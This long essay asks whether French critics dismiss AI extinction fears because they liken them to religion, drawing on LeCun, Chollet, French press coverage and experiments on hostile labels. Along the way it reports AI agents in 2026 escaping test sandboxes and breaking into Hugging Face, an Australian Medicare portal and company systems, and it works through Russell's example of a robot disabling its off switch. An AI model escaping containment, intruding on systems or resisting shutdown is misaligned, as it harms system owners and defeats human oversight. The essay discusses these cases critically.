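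Researchers can avoid the problem by using data on individuals in many countries. Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026) did this for climate change in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, using survey answers from 28 countries. They estimated the effect of a person's own religion separately from the effect of living in a country with a particular religious history. People who regularly attended services generally saw less risk in climate change. Merely belonging to a religion had limited effects, which varied by country. At the national level, perceived risk was lower in mainly Christian countries, especially Protestant ones, than in countries with a Buddhist or Hindu majority.

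If AI were like climate change, people who never go to church would be slightly more worried about it than churchgoers, the opposite of what the claim about French secularity predicts. But Saunders and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which more religious people were more concerned about the climate. AI may also differ from climate change, because scientists have measured the warming but cannot measure a superintelligence that does not exist.

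None of these surveys ran the direct test, which would be to ask French people how likely they think it is that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity, and to compare believers with unbelievers of similar age, education and politics. The pollster would also need to ask unbelievers what they think of religion, because a person who has drifted away from the Church and a person who despises it would both tick "no religion".

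### The public and the intellectuals

The claim about France is mostly about people who publish their opinions, and polls rarely include them. If 500 of France's roughly 50 million adults write regularly about AI, a poll of 1,003 adults has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them.

Writers may also differ from the public. Cassely and Fourquet compare their results with a study of participants in Facebook groups about collapse, 85 per cent of whom had been in higher education. In the general population, people with no diploma were the most likely to believe in collapse. The Facebook study appeared in a magazine that Servigne co-founded, and it describes the participants, rather flatteringly, as good at handling scientific information. But the difference in education is large enough to show that people who discuss a catastrophe in public can be quite unlike those who expect one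 but don't discuss it publicly.

Intellectuals also often write against what they take to be popular opinion. A philosopher who knows that two thirds of the country expect civilisation to collapse may well become more suspicious of such predictions and treat AI doom as another case of national gloom. Public fear would then make French intellectuals more dismissive, and a poll showing that fear would be a misleading guide to their views.

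## Which came first in the public record, the doubt or the comparison

Surveys rarely reach the people who publish their opinions about AI, but their public statements are dated. If an author gave technical reasons for doubting AI doom years before calling it a religion, the religious comparison probably did not create the doubt. The French AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet have spoken about the subject for long enough to make this worth checking. The autumn of 2026 allows a different check, because French critics had to respond to alarming news within weeks. That news should have weakened any doubt that rested only on a lack of evidence.

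### LeCun on curves, dates and instincts

LeCun helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He directed Facebook's AI research and later became chief AI scientist at the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, the interviewer gave LeCun an easy opening to compare the singularity movement to a religion. The interviewer noted that LeCun already disagreed with many of the movement's ideas and asked why it was so popular in Silicon Valley. LeCun said the phenomenon puzzled him, then cited Neil Gershenfeld's remark that the first part of a sigmoid looks a lot like an exponential.

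A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, like the growth of bacteria in a dish. The bacteria double at regular intervals at first, as in exponential growth, but their numbers level off when food runs short. Early measurements alone aren't enough to tell the two curves apart. LeCun thought that progress in AI would very likely hit a limit too. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who dates the singularity by extending a trend. But it doesn't help us estimate how high the limit is, and AI doom only requires progress to level off well above human ability.

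In April 2017, Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were decades from matching human intelligence and "certainly far from superhuman AI" (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). Ganascia's book came out the same year, so the comparison with millenarianism was in print in French while LeCun's objection was still about timing.

While he was still head of the laboratory, LeCun also told Axios, in *Facebook's Yann LeCun*, that robots would not seek world domination. LeCun (2019) explained why in *Don't Fear the Terminator*. He argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, which leads to the impulse to dominate others, and that AI has neither because it never had to evolve. On this view, people who fear a power-hungry machine are projecting their own nature onto it.

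Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about AI, thought this missed the point. In a debate reproduced on the French site Parlons Futur, he argued that a robot with no instincts, no emotions and no desire except to fetch the coffee would still have a reason to stay switched on. Bengio pressed LeCun for a response, and LeCun recognised the argument as instrumental convergence.

Russell called it a simple mathematical observation, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch loses it 0.01 points. The robot can expect 0.9 points if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, although nobody gave it an instinct for survival. A sceptic can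 reply that engineers would add a penalty for touching the switch, but the dispute is then over whether they can foresee everything that needs a penalty.

LeCun's evolutionary objection does not answer Russell, but it is an argument about how machines work, so he was examining AI doom on its merits.

### The "apocalyptic cult"

The articles that report LeCun's religious language describe him as chief AI scientist at Meta, a name the company adopted in October 2021, so they appeared at least four years after his remarks to the Wall Street Journal. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult". He may have used such words earlier on social media, where he posts often, but only an example from before April 2017 would put the comparison before the doubt.

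The technical objections continued alongside the insult. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character*, from late 2023, quotes a Financial Times interview in which LeCun again called the fear of extinction preposterous and said it owed more to science fiction than to reality. LeCun repeated that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and added that designers could give AI systems a "moral character". Belshaw finds the point about domination reasonable but laughs at the idea of moral character, because people get around language models' safeguards so easily. TechSpot reports that LeCun does not rule out AI with general human ability, but doubts that more advanced language models will lead to it.

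The change between 2017 and the cult remarks seems to be political. In The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun complains that a small number of radicals, with money from "wealthy-yet-terrified donors", have a major influence on policymakers, and says this is why it has become necessary to oppose them. He also says that prophecies of doom make people depressed and passive when they should be looking for solutions. He concedes that people shouldn't dismiss a risk just because it is frightening.

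Muffett's *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism* reprints a more openly political post by LeCun. He writes in his opponents' voice, setting out their plan in numbered steps. They want a remote kill switch in AI systems, permanent liability for developers and a ban on open-source AI, and a few steps later they decide to scare the public with "prophecies of doom". The religious word "prophecies" is a minor part of a complaint about regulation. Meta, LeCun's employer, was then releasing its models for download, so he was defending its strategy as well as a scientific opinion.

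### Chollet's two cults

Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published an essay in 2017 arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion. The remarks that The Decoder quotes date from 2023 at the earliest, because they respond to messages from the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group founded that year. As with LeCun, Chollet's doubt therefore appears in the public record before his comparison.

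Chollet calls both "AI doomers" and "singularitarians" eschatological cults, citing their followers' behavior. He hears from people who have stopped saving for retirement, some because they are sure AI will kill them within ten or twenty years, and others because they expect to be living in an Eden of abundance by then. This is fairer than most versions of the religion comparison, since it does not give the doomers a paradise they don't believe in. Chollet also dismisses both groups on technical grounds, arguing that the AI of the day lacked intelligence and generality.

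Whether it is foolish to stop saving for retirement because of AI depends on whether the forecast of extinction is right, so Chollet's comparison with a cult can't replace his technical reason for doubting that forecast. A patient with a terminal diagnosis may also stop saving, and nobody would call that a cult. The behaviour Chollet describes does look excessive, though, since somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent still has a 90 per cent chance of needing a pension.

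Neither LeCun nor Chollet is good evidence about French culture. Both built their reputations inside American companies, and Forlini interviewed LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) in New York, where he had long taught. Both men made these remarks in English, and Andreessen, an American, also uses the word "cult". The science does not determine the conclusion either, since Hinton and Bengio shared LeCun's award and much of his scientific training but came to fear the danger he laughs at.

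The dates also record only what people chose to publish. LeCun may have thought the singularity was a cult all along and, to be polite, told IEEE Spectrum that he was "puzzled." His language may also have changed because readers of a technical magazine expect technical reasons, while social media rewards insults. Even a complete archive of what he has published couldn't show the order in which he thought these things. But the published record does make it unlikely that his objection to AI doom began with the comparison to religion.

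### Two events that tested different doubts

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. His message passed 50 million views overnight, according to Lautier's article *Ce chercheur claque la porte d'Anthropic* on the French technology site Mac4Ever. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that he too believed AI could kill everyone. He put the risk at more than 10 per cent over the decade and said the company had no plan for aligning a superintelligence.

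The break-in bears on the doubt that an AI system would pursue a goal by means its makers never intended, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can build a superintelligence. The resignation bears on the suspicion that companies talk about extinction to sell their products, though a researcher's fear is not evidence about the machines themselves. Lautier reports that Coxon was leaving the whole industry. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing "This is not a marketing stunt", and as adding that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private, which is the opposite of what they would do if they were exaggerating the fear to sell products.

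How much reason critics had to change their minds therefore depended on their objection. Those who had thought AI agents too passive to cause trouble should have reconsidered after July, and those who had attributed the whole forecast to greed should have done so after September. A critic who doubted only that superintelligence was near could reasonably keep that view.

LeCun responded to the break-in by telling Forlini, whose article appeared on 1 October, that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and that they were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done exactly what people asked, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right about the sandboxes. But the agents still chose a means that nobody had asked for, and better containment would be a full answer only if it also held against far more capable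 systems.

LeCun's vocabulary had changed, but it was no gentler. The insults that Forlini reports are mostly medical. LeCun called Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and then "crazy", and he attributed "paranoia" to supporters of effective altruism inside the laboratories. Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement, and many of its members worry about AI. Calling a man deluded gives readers no more reason to examine his argument than saying he belongs to a cult.

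LeCun also objects to warnings that are not about the apocalypse. Angelo (2026) reported in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that in May he attacked company chiefs who warned about unemployment. He told Forlini that telling the public "AI can kill us all" is "incredibly destructive". Objecting to a forecast about jobs requires no theory of millenarianism, so his dislike of alarm seems to come before any judgement about religion. He also has a commercial interest. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes his new company, AMI Labs, as a Paris firm that builds "world models" for industry, an alternative to the language models his rivals sell.

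### The French reaction, September to November

Atlantico's *10% de chances d’être tous éliminés de la surface de la planète* (2026) appeared two days after Coxon resigned. The French news site put the label "Apocalypse" above the article, but it used the religious word as a headline, without a theory behind it. It asked five contributors factual questions about what AI systems can do today and whether they could become autonomous enough to escape human control. An editor who thought the fear was mere superstition probably wouldn't have given it a forty-minute read.

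Thibault Prévost, whose 2024 book had already called the company chiefs prophets, responded the following week on the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images. In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), he mentions the break-in and calls Coxon's message an "apocalyptic prophecy". He treats both as episodes in a week of media panic, which he says greatly pleased the industry. He puts quotation marks around "lanceur d'alerte", the French for whistleblower. After two years and a major incident, he was still making the comparison, now about a researcher who had just left the companies he accuses of profiting.

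Lautier gives Coxon's case more space. He reports Coxon's view that the situation could be out of control by the end of 2027, and Coxon's call for costly measures that could include a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities. Lautier then remarks that end-of-the-world language is nothing new in Silicon Valley and always makes the products look more impressive.

Some writers kept the word "apocalypse" but changed what it referred to. In *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, an opinion piece in the online magazine Synth, Fourquet and Cattan (2026) identify the "real" apocalypse as AI's dangers to democracy. The full title ends with our souls served on a platter. (Jean Lou Fourquet is not the pollster who studied belief in collapse.) The fear is serious, but readers can turn to it without having answered the question of extinction, since AI could both damage democracy and kill people.

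Benoit (2026) makes the argument about profit most fully, in *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*. The article appeared on 22 October on Blast, an independent news site that campaigns against corruption. Benoit argues that the idea of existential risk is deliberately vague, and that it attracts investors' money, lets the AI giants write the rules and distracts people from real damage, such as energy use and threatened jobs.

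But the people he groups together want very different things. In his introduction, he lists engineers who quit in protest, bosses who ask for safeguards and billionaires who quote the Apocalypse, and says they are all announcing the end of the world because of AI. Thiel, the best-known of these billionaires, thinks that people who warn about AI are doing the Antichrist's work. It is also unfair to call Coxon or Hubinger "vague", since they gave a probability and a decade, though they were vague about how the catastrophe would happen.

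The companies' own conduct also counts against the claim that fear is good for business. Senioractu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*, a column on a French website for older readers, lists the summer's incidents and when they became public. On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was collecting health statistics broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government. Google learned in late July that its Gemini AI had entered the systems of three companies, but admitted it only in mid-September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. If such stories helped to sell AI, the companies would have disclosed them sooner. Benoit could answer that investors are drawn to talk of a distant, unspecified doom, whereas a documented break-in creates legal trouble. That is plausible, but it means that the incidents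 are not part of the sales pitch and still need to be explained.

LeCun disagrees with these critics about who profits. He told Forlini that talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". So French critics who all think the fear is excessive disagree about whether it helps or hurts business, and neither view shows that the fear is wrong.

The Senioractu columnist comes closest to changing his position. Writing the day after Coxon testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, he takes Coxon seriously as someone who knows the subject better than most commentators. He recounts that one of Anthropic's models continued an attack after working out that its target was probably a real company. He concludes that talk of a risk to humanity no longer belongs only to "illuminés", or cranks, who love science fiction. Yet he still cannot join those who predict disaster,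 and he asks in his title whether we should fear the user more than the technology.

Other French sources took the warning at face value without having to change their minds. ChannelNews' *Un chercheur d'Anthropic démissionne en accusant les géants de l'IA* (2026) quotes the association Pause IA, which said that when the builders of a technology admit they do not know how to control it, "we must listen to them". *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), from the financial site Boursorama, soberly reports Coxon's testimony that developers cannot prevent models from setting their own goals and that another incident like July's, with a much more powerful AI, is likely.

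In *L'IA va-t-elle tous nous tuer?*, a November article from Québec, Blanc (2026) uses the religious comparison as an insult but also examines the forecast. She complains about "prophets of the apocalypse" and finds the people who sell AI tools just as lazy. She then lists what extinction would require: a truly autonomous general intelligence, goals that stay coherent over time, the ability to act on a large scale in the physical world, and the simultaneous failure of every layer of control. After multiplying these uncertainties, she concludes that the risk is real but extinction is not certain. She cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was about 5 per cent, and remarks that no engineer would build a bridge with a one in twenty chance of collapse.

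Her multiplication can be illustrated with numbers. If four conditions each have a probability of about 47 per cent given the ones before, their combined probability is about 5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is 41 per cent. Someone who thinks that coherent goals would make a machine much better at defeating its controls will choose the higher numbers, so a long list of conditions does not by itself make the risk small. This disagreement is about probabilities, and the prophets in Blanc's opening paragraph have no bearing on it.

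None of these French authors announced a change of mind. Durano had reported the break-in as fact and kept her charge of heresy, but she already feared the technology. Prévost and Benoit kept much the same language after the evidence changed in July. This fits the explanation that their comparison came from distrust of Silicon Valley, since people who distrust the companies will give little weight to their employees' fears. It fits less well with the explanation that the comparison merely reported a lack of evidence. Keeping the comparison is weaker evidence than dropping it would have been, though, because a critic who keeps it for six weeks may only be slow, or may think, as LeCun does, that a bad sandbox has little to do with superintelligence. Writers who did reconsider may also have stopped using religious language, which would make them harder to find.

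| Author | Earliest documented technical doubt | Earliest documented religious comparison | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | By April 2017: human-level AI is decades away | Not before October 2021: "apocalyptic cult" | No concern about extinction; blames bad sandboxes and "paranoia" |
| Chollet | 2017: essay against the intelligence explosion | Not before 2023: "eschatological cults" | Not established |
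| Prévost | 2024: AI cannot bring about the end of time, in the same book as the comparison | 2024: "prophets" | Coxon's warning is a prophecy that pleases the industry |
| Durano | September 2026: AI has no existence of its own | September 2026: millenarian heresy | Fears the technology and blames the people behind it |
| Fourquet and Cattan | None documented | October 2026: the "real" apocalypse | The danger is to democracy |
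| Benoit | None documented; the objection is about profit | October 2026: the end of the world as a scenario that serves the companies | Existential risk hides present damage |
| Columnist in Senioractu | None documented | October 2026: "illuminés", in passing | Takes the incidents seriously but does not expect doom |

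## Experiments on whether a hostile label changes belief

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows the comparison of AI doom to religion to randomly chosen readers and tests whether it changes their minds. Psychologists have run similar experiments on cults, conspiracy theories and crime, and a few on alarming texts about AI, mostly with American or British participants.

### Cults

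In *The Psychological Framing of Cults* (1992), the psychologist Jeffrey Pfeifer asked people to read about a young man who joins a group and goes through its indoctrination. He told some readers that the group was the Moonies, the followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, and others that it was the Marines or the Catholic Church. The text was otherwise the same, but the name significantly affected how readers rated the group's methods and the young man.

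The readers were not necessarily being unreasonable, because a name can supply relevant information as well as prejudice. For example, some readers may know that Marines sign up for a fixed term, which the text left out. But Pfeifer also found that participants generally knew about cults mainly from indirect sources, so much of what they knew was probably hearsay.

*The public perception of "cults" and "new religious movements"* (2006), by Paul Olson, surveyed people in Nebraska about how far they accept such groups, comparing the term "cult" with the milder "new religious movement", which many scholars prefer. Both studies concern attitudes to a group rather than belief in its teachings. A French reader who hears that doomers are a cult may think less of them without changing his estimate of the risk. But people who dislike a group can more easily leave its arguments unread, which would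 already be a form of dismissal.

### Conspiracy theories

The label "conspiracy theory" is a closer match, because people apply it to claims about the world. Politicians use it to dismiss accusations, and scholars had widely assumed that this works. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Wood tested this assumption in two experiments with Americans he recruited online.

In the first experiment, 150 people rated how likely various claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some claims were speculative, such as a cover-up of UFOs. Others referred to real events, such as the American government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. For all the claims, 67 participants saw the label "conspiracy theories" and the other 83 saw "ideas". The speculative claims scored 2.46 in both groups. The real ones scored 3.34 when labelled conspiracy theories and 3.23 when labelled ideas, a difference small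 enough to be due to chance.

Those participants may already have made up their minds, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. He showed 802 people a mock news article in which Canada's Conservatives denied misusing public money to pay for a re-election campaign. The headline contained either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations". On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' average endorsement of the accusations was 4.81 with the first headline and 4.89 with the second. Given the size of the sample, the "Conspiracy Theories" label is unlikely to have lowered endorsement by more than about a quarter of a point.

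However, participants saw the label only once before giving their opinion, they had little stake in Canadian politics, and they answered anonymously. Wood suggested that people might more readily reject an idea labelled a conspiracy theory in front of their peers.

Other researchers later tried a harsher wording on 1,000 American adults, using the theory that Lee Harvey Oswald did not kill President Kennedy alone. Strong support for it fell from 48 per cent with a neutral statement to 30 per cent with one that called the theory an unjustified belief and "just another conspiracy theory". Part of the drop may have occurred because people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, and agreeing with the neutral statement meant accepting the theory, while agreeing with the hostile one meant rejecting it.

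Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, asked nearly the same question that arises about AI doom. They first repeated Wood's test with 170 Americans and got a similar result. Average agreement with the claims they took from Wood was 2.96 out of 5 under the hostile label and 2.92 under the neutral one. One of their fourteen comparisons was statistically significant, about what chance would produce.

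At the end, Douglas and colleagues checked which term participants remembered. In the neutral group, 42 of the 85 said they had read about "conspiracy theories", so they had apparently supplied the label themselves. The researchers removed everyone who had misremembered and still found no effect, but this left only 43 people in the neutral group, too few to reveal a small effect.

They then found that, among 199 British undergraduates, those who believed a statement less were more inclined to call it a conspiracy theory. The correlations were weak, at −0.17 and −0.22 for two sets of statements, so disbelief accounted for 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in use of the label.

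The last two studies tested whether disbelief causes people to choose the label, by varying how plausible the statements were. In one, 150 Americans rated pairs of claims, such as that the American government deliberately caused the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that it deliberately caused the Asian tsunami of 2004. In the other, each of 151 Americans saw only the more plausible or only the less plausible versions. This second sample rated how far each claim was a conspiracy theory, giving the less plausible claims 4.13 out of 5 and the more plausible ones 3.40. Plausibility explained about 16 per cent of the variation, a large effect by psychology's usual standards.

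But the less plausible claims were often more conspiratorial. In one pair, the first claim was that pharmaceutical companies conducted risky research that could harm the public, and the second was that they deliberately spread diseases. The second is harder to believe, but it is also much closer to what "conspiracy theory" means. Participants may have been responding to the conspiratorial content rather than to their own disbelief. AI forecasts have the same problem, since the hope of living forever as an uploaded mind is both harder to believe than a warning about accidents and more like a religion.

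Even so, these studies are the closest model for the French case, and they support the view that doubt comes before the hostile label. LeCun's record fits this view, because he published his technical doubts before he talked of a cult. Douglas and colleagues do not rule out that labels can also influence belief. They point out that years of repetition might change belief where one short session cannot, and that the term "fake news", which sceptics also favour, does seem to immediately affect whether people think something is true.

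### Reasons that come after the conclusion

*The Enigma of Reason* (2017), by the French cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, offers a general account of reasoning that would explain such results. They argue that people reason mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. People reach most conclusions by intuition, quickly and without conscious steps, then look for supporting reasons and tend to stop at the first ones that seem good enough. They are more demanding about other people's reasons, especially when they dislike the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect a person thinking alone to grow more confident in a mistake, and a group whose members disagree to have a better chance of correcting it.

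Suppose a critic hears that AI will kill everyone within ten years and immediately finds it absurd. Asked why, he may mention S-shaped curves to an engineer and millenarianism to readers who studied Aron at school. His doubt is the same in both cases, but he chooses a reason to suit the audience. If French authors do the same, secular culture could explain why they compare AI doom to religion, but not why they doubt the prediction.

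On this account, a critic who became convinced that the comparison was wrong would usually keep his doubt and find another reason for it. Readers who already fear AI would quickly see the comparison's flaws, while sceptics would overlook them. The comparison could still persuade undecided readers if they thought it a good reason for doubt, since Mercier and Sperber think people can recognise good arguments from others.

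The account applies equally to doomers, some of whom may have felt the fear first and learned about instrumental convergence later.

### Metaphors

Most French authors who call AI doom a religion are using a metaphor, and metaphors may influence people without their noticing. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, described a city's crime as either a beast or a virus and asked readers what to do about it. Readers of the beast version were more likely to want more police, and readers of the virus version were more likely to want social reform. They explained their choice by citing more substantive information, often numbers, and did not recognise the metaphor's influence. The metaphor made more difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican, but this shows a large effect only if the parties were far apart on the question.

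If this is right, a critic may sincerely say that his doubt rests on technical evidence and be wrong, because the comparison with religion could have influenced him before he looked for the evidence. Asking critics for their reasons would therefore not settle whether it did.

The effect has been hard to confirm, though. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) had readers choose from a list of solutions instead of proposing their own. Gerard Steen and two colleagues followed up this version in four experiments published in 2014. They added a text without the metaphor and, in two experiments, also asked for readers' preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor, but people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read.

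In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) found that general opinion about crime had shifted but the metaphors still had an influence. They stressed that such research needs up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled texts. An effect this sensitive to details is a weak basis for a claim about a whole country's intellectuals.

Readers of both versions accepted that the city had a crime problem, and the experiments tested whether the metaphor changed what they wanted done about it. Calling AI doom a religion might similarly reduce support for a treaty among people whose estimate of the risk stayed the same.

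### Alarming texts about AI

The nearest experiment on AI tested another kind of loaded language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people in the United States articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions attributed human abilities to the machines, such as the ability to "think", and the others avoided such language. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on twelve of thirteen measures, including the fear of losing control of AI.

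Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they also worried more about losing control, the question closest to AI doom. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, which could account for part of the drop in confidence.

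The contrast suggests that readers pay more attention to what a text claims than to how it is worded. The religion comparison may fall between the two, because its wording also makes a claim about the believers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. According to the University of Zurich, texts about existential threats increased participants' fear of them, but participants remained much more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. This counts against Benoit's claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from real damage. However, participants read far less about extinction in these experiments than people who regularly follow the news do.

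Prior knowledge also seems to matter. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Soares co-wrote the book, the audience chose to come, and the survey had no comparison group. Still, an author who has written about AI for ten years is likely to resemble the experts, and one hostile word would probably change his view even less than an evening of argument would.

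Experts can also be unfamiliar with the arguments they reject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. They may have been unconcerned because they had not read the arguments, or they may have seen no point in reading arguments for something they already doubted. In the second case, they would have dismissed the arguments without needing to see them as religious.

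### From paid volunteers to French authors

The one experimental result from France concerns fear of social exclusion. Douglas and colleagues describe how Anthony Lantian's team asked French internet users to write for or against conspiracy theories about the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*. Those who had to defend the theories feared exclusion more, because they expected others to think badly of them. All participants saw the term "conspiracy theories", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the theories themselves.

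A hostile label could silence people without convincing them. A French philosopher who privately gives AI doom a 10 per cent chance may prefer not to publish that figure once colleagues have called the idea a religion. French writing about AI would then look more dismissive than French authors are. Wood's anonymous questionnaires could not have detected this reticence.

Intellectuals also know more and take longer than people who spend a few minutes on a survey for a small fee, and they have to defend their opinions in public. According to Mercier and Sperber, this should make them better at finding reasons for what they already think. French intellectuals often apply the religious label themselves, so studies of who chooses a label are more relevant to them than studies of its effect on readers.

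The label "religion" may also affect readers differently from "conspiracy theory". A churchgoing American may find it neutral, while a French rationalist in Allard's tradition would take it as an accusation. In Douglas's first study, half of the neutral group thought of conspiracy theories without prompting, so the label could add little. Few readers would spontaneously call a warning about AI millenarian, so the religious label has more room to change opinions, and the negative results for "conspiracy theory" may not apply to it.

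### The missing experiment

A direct test would need French and American readers. Two weeks before the main session, they would estimate the chance of AI doom this century and answer questions about their views on religion, their trust in AI companies and how much they had read about the subject. The delay would make it harder for them to repeat their first estimate.

Everyone would then read the same one-page argument for AI doom. One group would first read a neutral introduction, another would read that critics regard the argument as a new millenarian religion, and a third would read that critics regard it as a sales pitch. The third group is necessary because any insult might lower belief, whether or not it mentions religion. The researchers would have to check beforehand that the French and English introductions sounded equally harsh.

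Afterwards, participants would give a new estimate, say which step of the argument they found weakest, and choose whether to read a longer version. Participants who chose not to read on and objected only to the kind of people who believe in AI doom would count as dismissing the argument.

A second experiment would study how people choose the label, as Douglas and colleagues did. No introduction would mention religion. Half the readers would get extra evidence for the forecast, such as an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the other half would get evidence against it, such as a technical limit that nobody has overcome. The forecast would stay the same, so the evidence would change its plausibility without changing its resemblance to a religion. The researchers would also attribute the forecast to either the head of an AI company or an academic with nothing to sell. Participants would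 then choose the best description from a list such as "hypothesis", "warning", "prophecy", "religion" and "advertisement".

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The religious introduction lowers estimates or stops people reading, and does so more than the sales-pitch introduction | The comparison causes dismissal |
| The religious introduction changes nothing, but evidence against the forecast makes people choose "religion" more often | Doubt comes first |
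| People who think a company head wrote the argument believe it less and choose "religion" more often | Distrust of Silicon Valley causes both |
| The religious introduction has more effect in France, mainly on readers who are hostile to religion | Secular rationalism makes the comparison more damaging |

More than one of these results could occur together. Only the last bears directly on French secularity, and it is also the most expensive to test. Suppose the religious introduction lowers belief by 0.2 standard deviations in France, a small effect, and not at all in the United States. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, the standard formula gives 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2², or about 785 people per group. Two introductions in two countries would therefore require about 3,100 people. If participants were also asked for their beliefs beforehand,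 and those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, about half as many people would be enough.

No researcher could recruit that many French writers. With 100 in each of two groups and no earlier answers from them, an effect would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations for the experiment to have the same chance of detecting it. Established critics would also recognise the argument, and some have already published the comparison. Doctoral students and young journalists would be better participants, because many have not yet taken a public position.

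## Whether resemblance to religion is a reason to dismiss a forecast

Even if an experiment showed that the religious label makes readers doubt AI doom, those readers might be right to doubt it. If most forecasts that sound like prophecies turn out false, then AI doom's resemblance to prophecy is some evidence against it.

Thelot concludes from the resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy, writing that the AI apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears" and that the warnings are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Thelot does not say which part of the resemblance justifies this conclusion, but the essay contains the beginnings of three independent arguments. The remark about anxieties is about where the belief comes from. Thelot also points to the record of such predictions, citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody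 expected the world to end. Finally, by calling superintelligence "quasi-magical", Thelot hints that people believe in it without evidence.

### Where the belief comes from

People may expect AI to kill everyone because they have lost their religion and still need an apocalypse. Aron explained the appeal of communism in roughly this way, and Geraci suspects something similar in Silicon Valley. Even if this explanation is correct, concluding from it that the forecast is false would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by how people came to hold it.

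*Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (Moynihan, Noema, February 2024) gives a French example. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, thought that technological civilisation was covering the planet with ever faster flows of information and so building a kind of planetary brain. He expected this to require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan calls the forecast entirely religious at root. Yet a network of fast information flows does now cover the planet, so Teilhard got at least that much right by reasoning from theology. Studying his faith could not have shown anyone which parts of his forecast would hold.

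The origins of a belief do matter when the only reason to hold it is that other people do. Most readers cannot assess the argument for AI doom in detail, and many take it seriously because Hinton and Bengio do. If a critic showed that both men would have become afraid whatever they had learned about neural networks, their fear would no longer be evidence about AI. The argument about goals and resources would still be just as strong for anyone able to follow it. The critic would need evidence about these two men in particular, because a general human need for comfort could equally explain why other people refuse to be afraid.

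The supposed religious origin of AI doom is open to dispute. Moynihan (2020) argues in *Existential risk and human extinction* that people before the Enlightenment could hardly conceive of a species going extinct, because they assumed that the cosmos was inherently moral and as full of beings as it could be. Geologists then discovered that the Earth had a catastrophic past, demographers treated humanity as a biological species in a precarious position, and probability theory let people assess remote hazards. If this is right, Christian tradition made extinction harder to imagine, and someone who feels sure that the universe would never allow it may owe more to religion than someone who predicts it.

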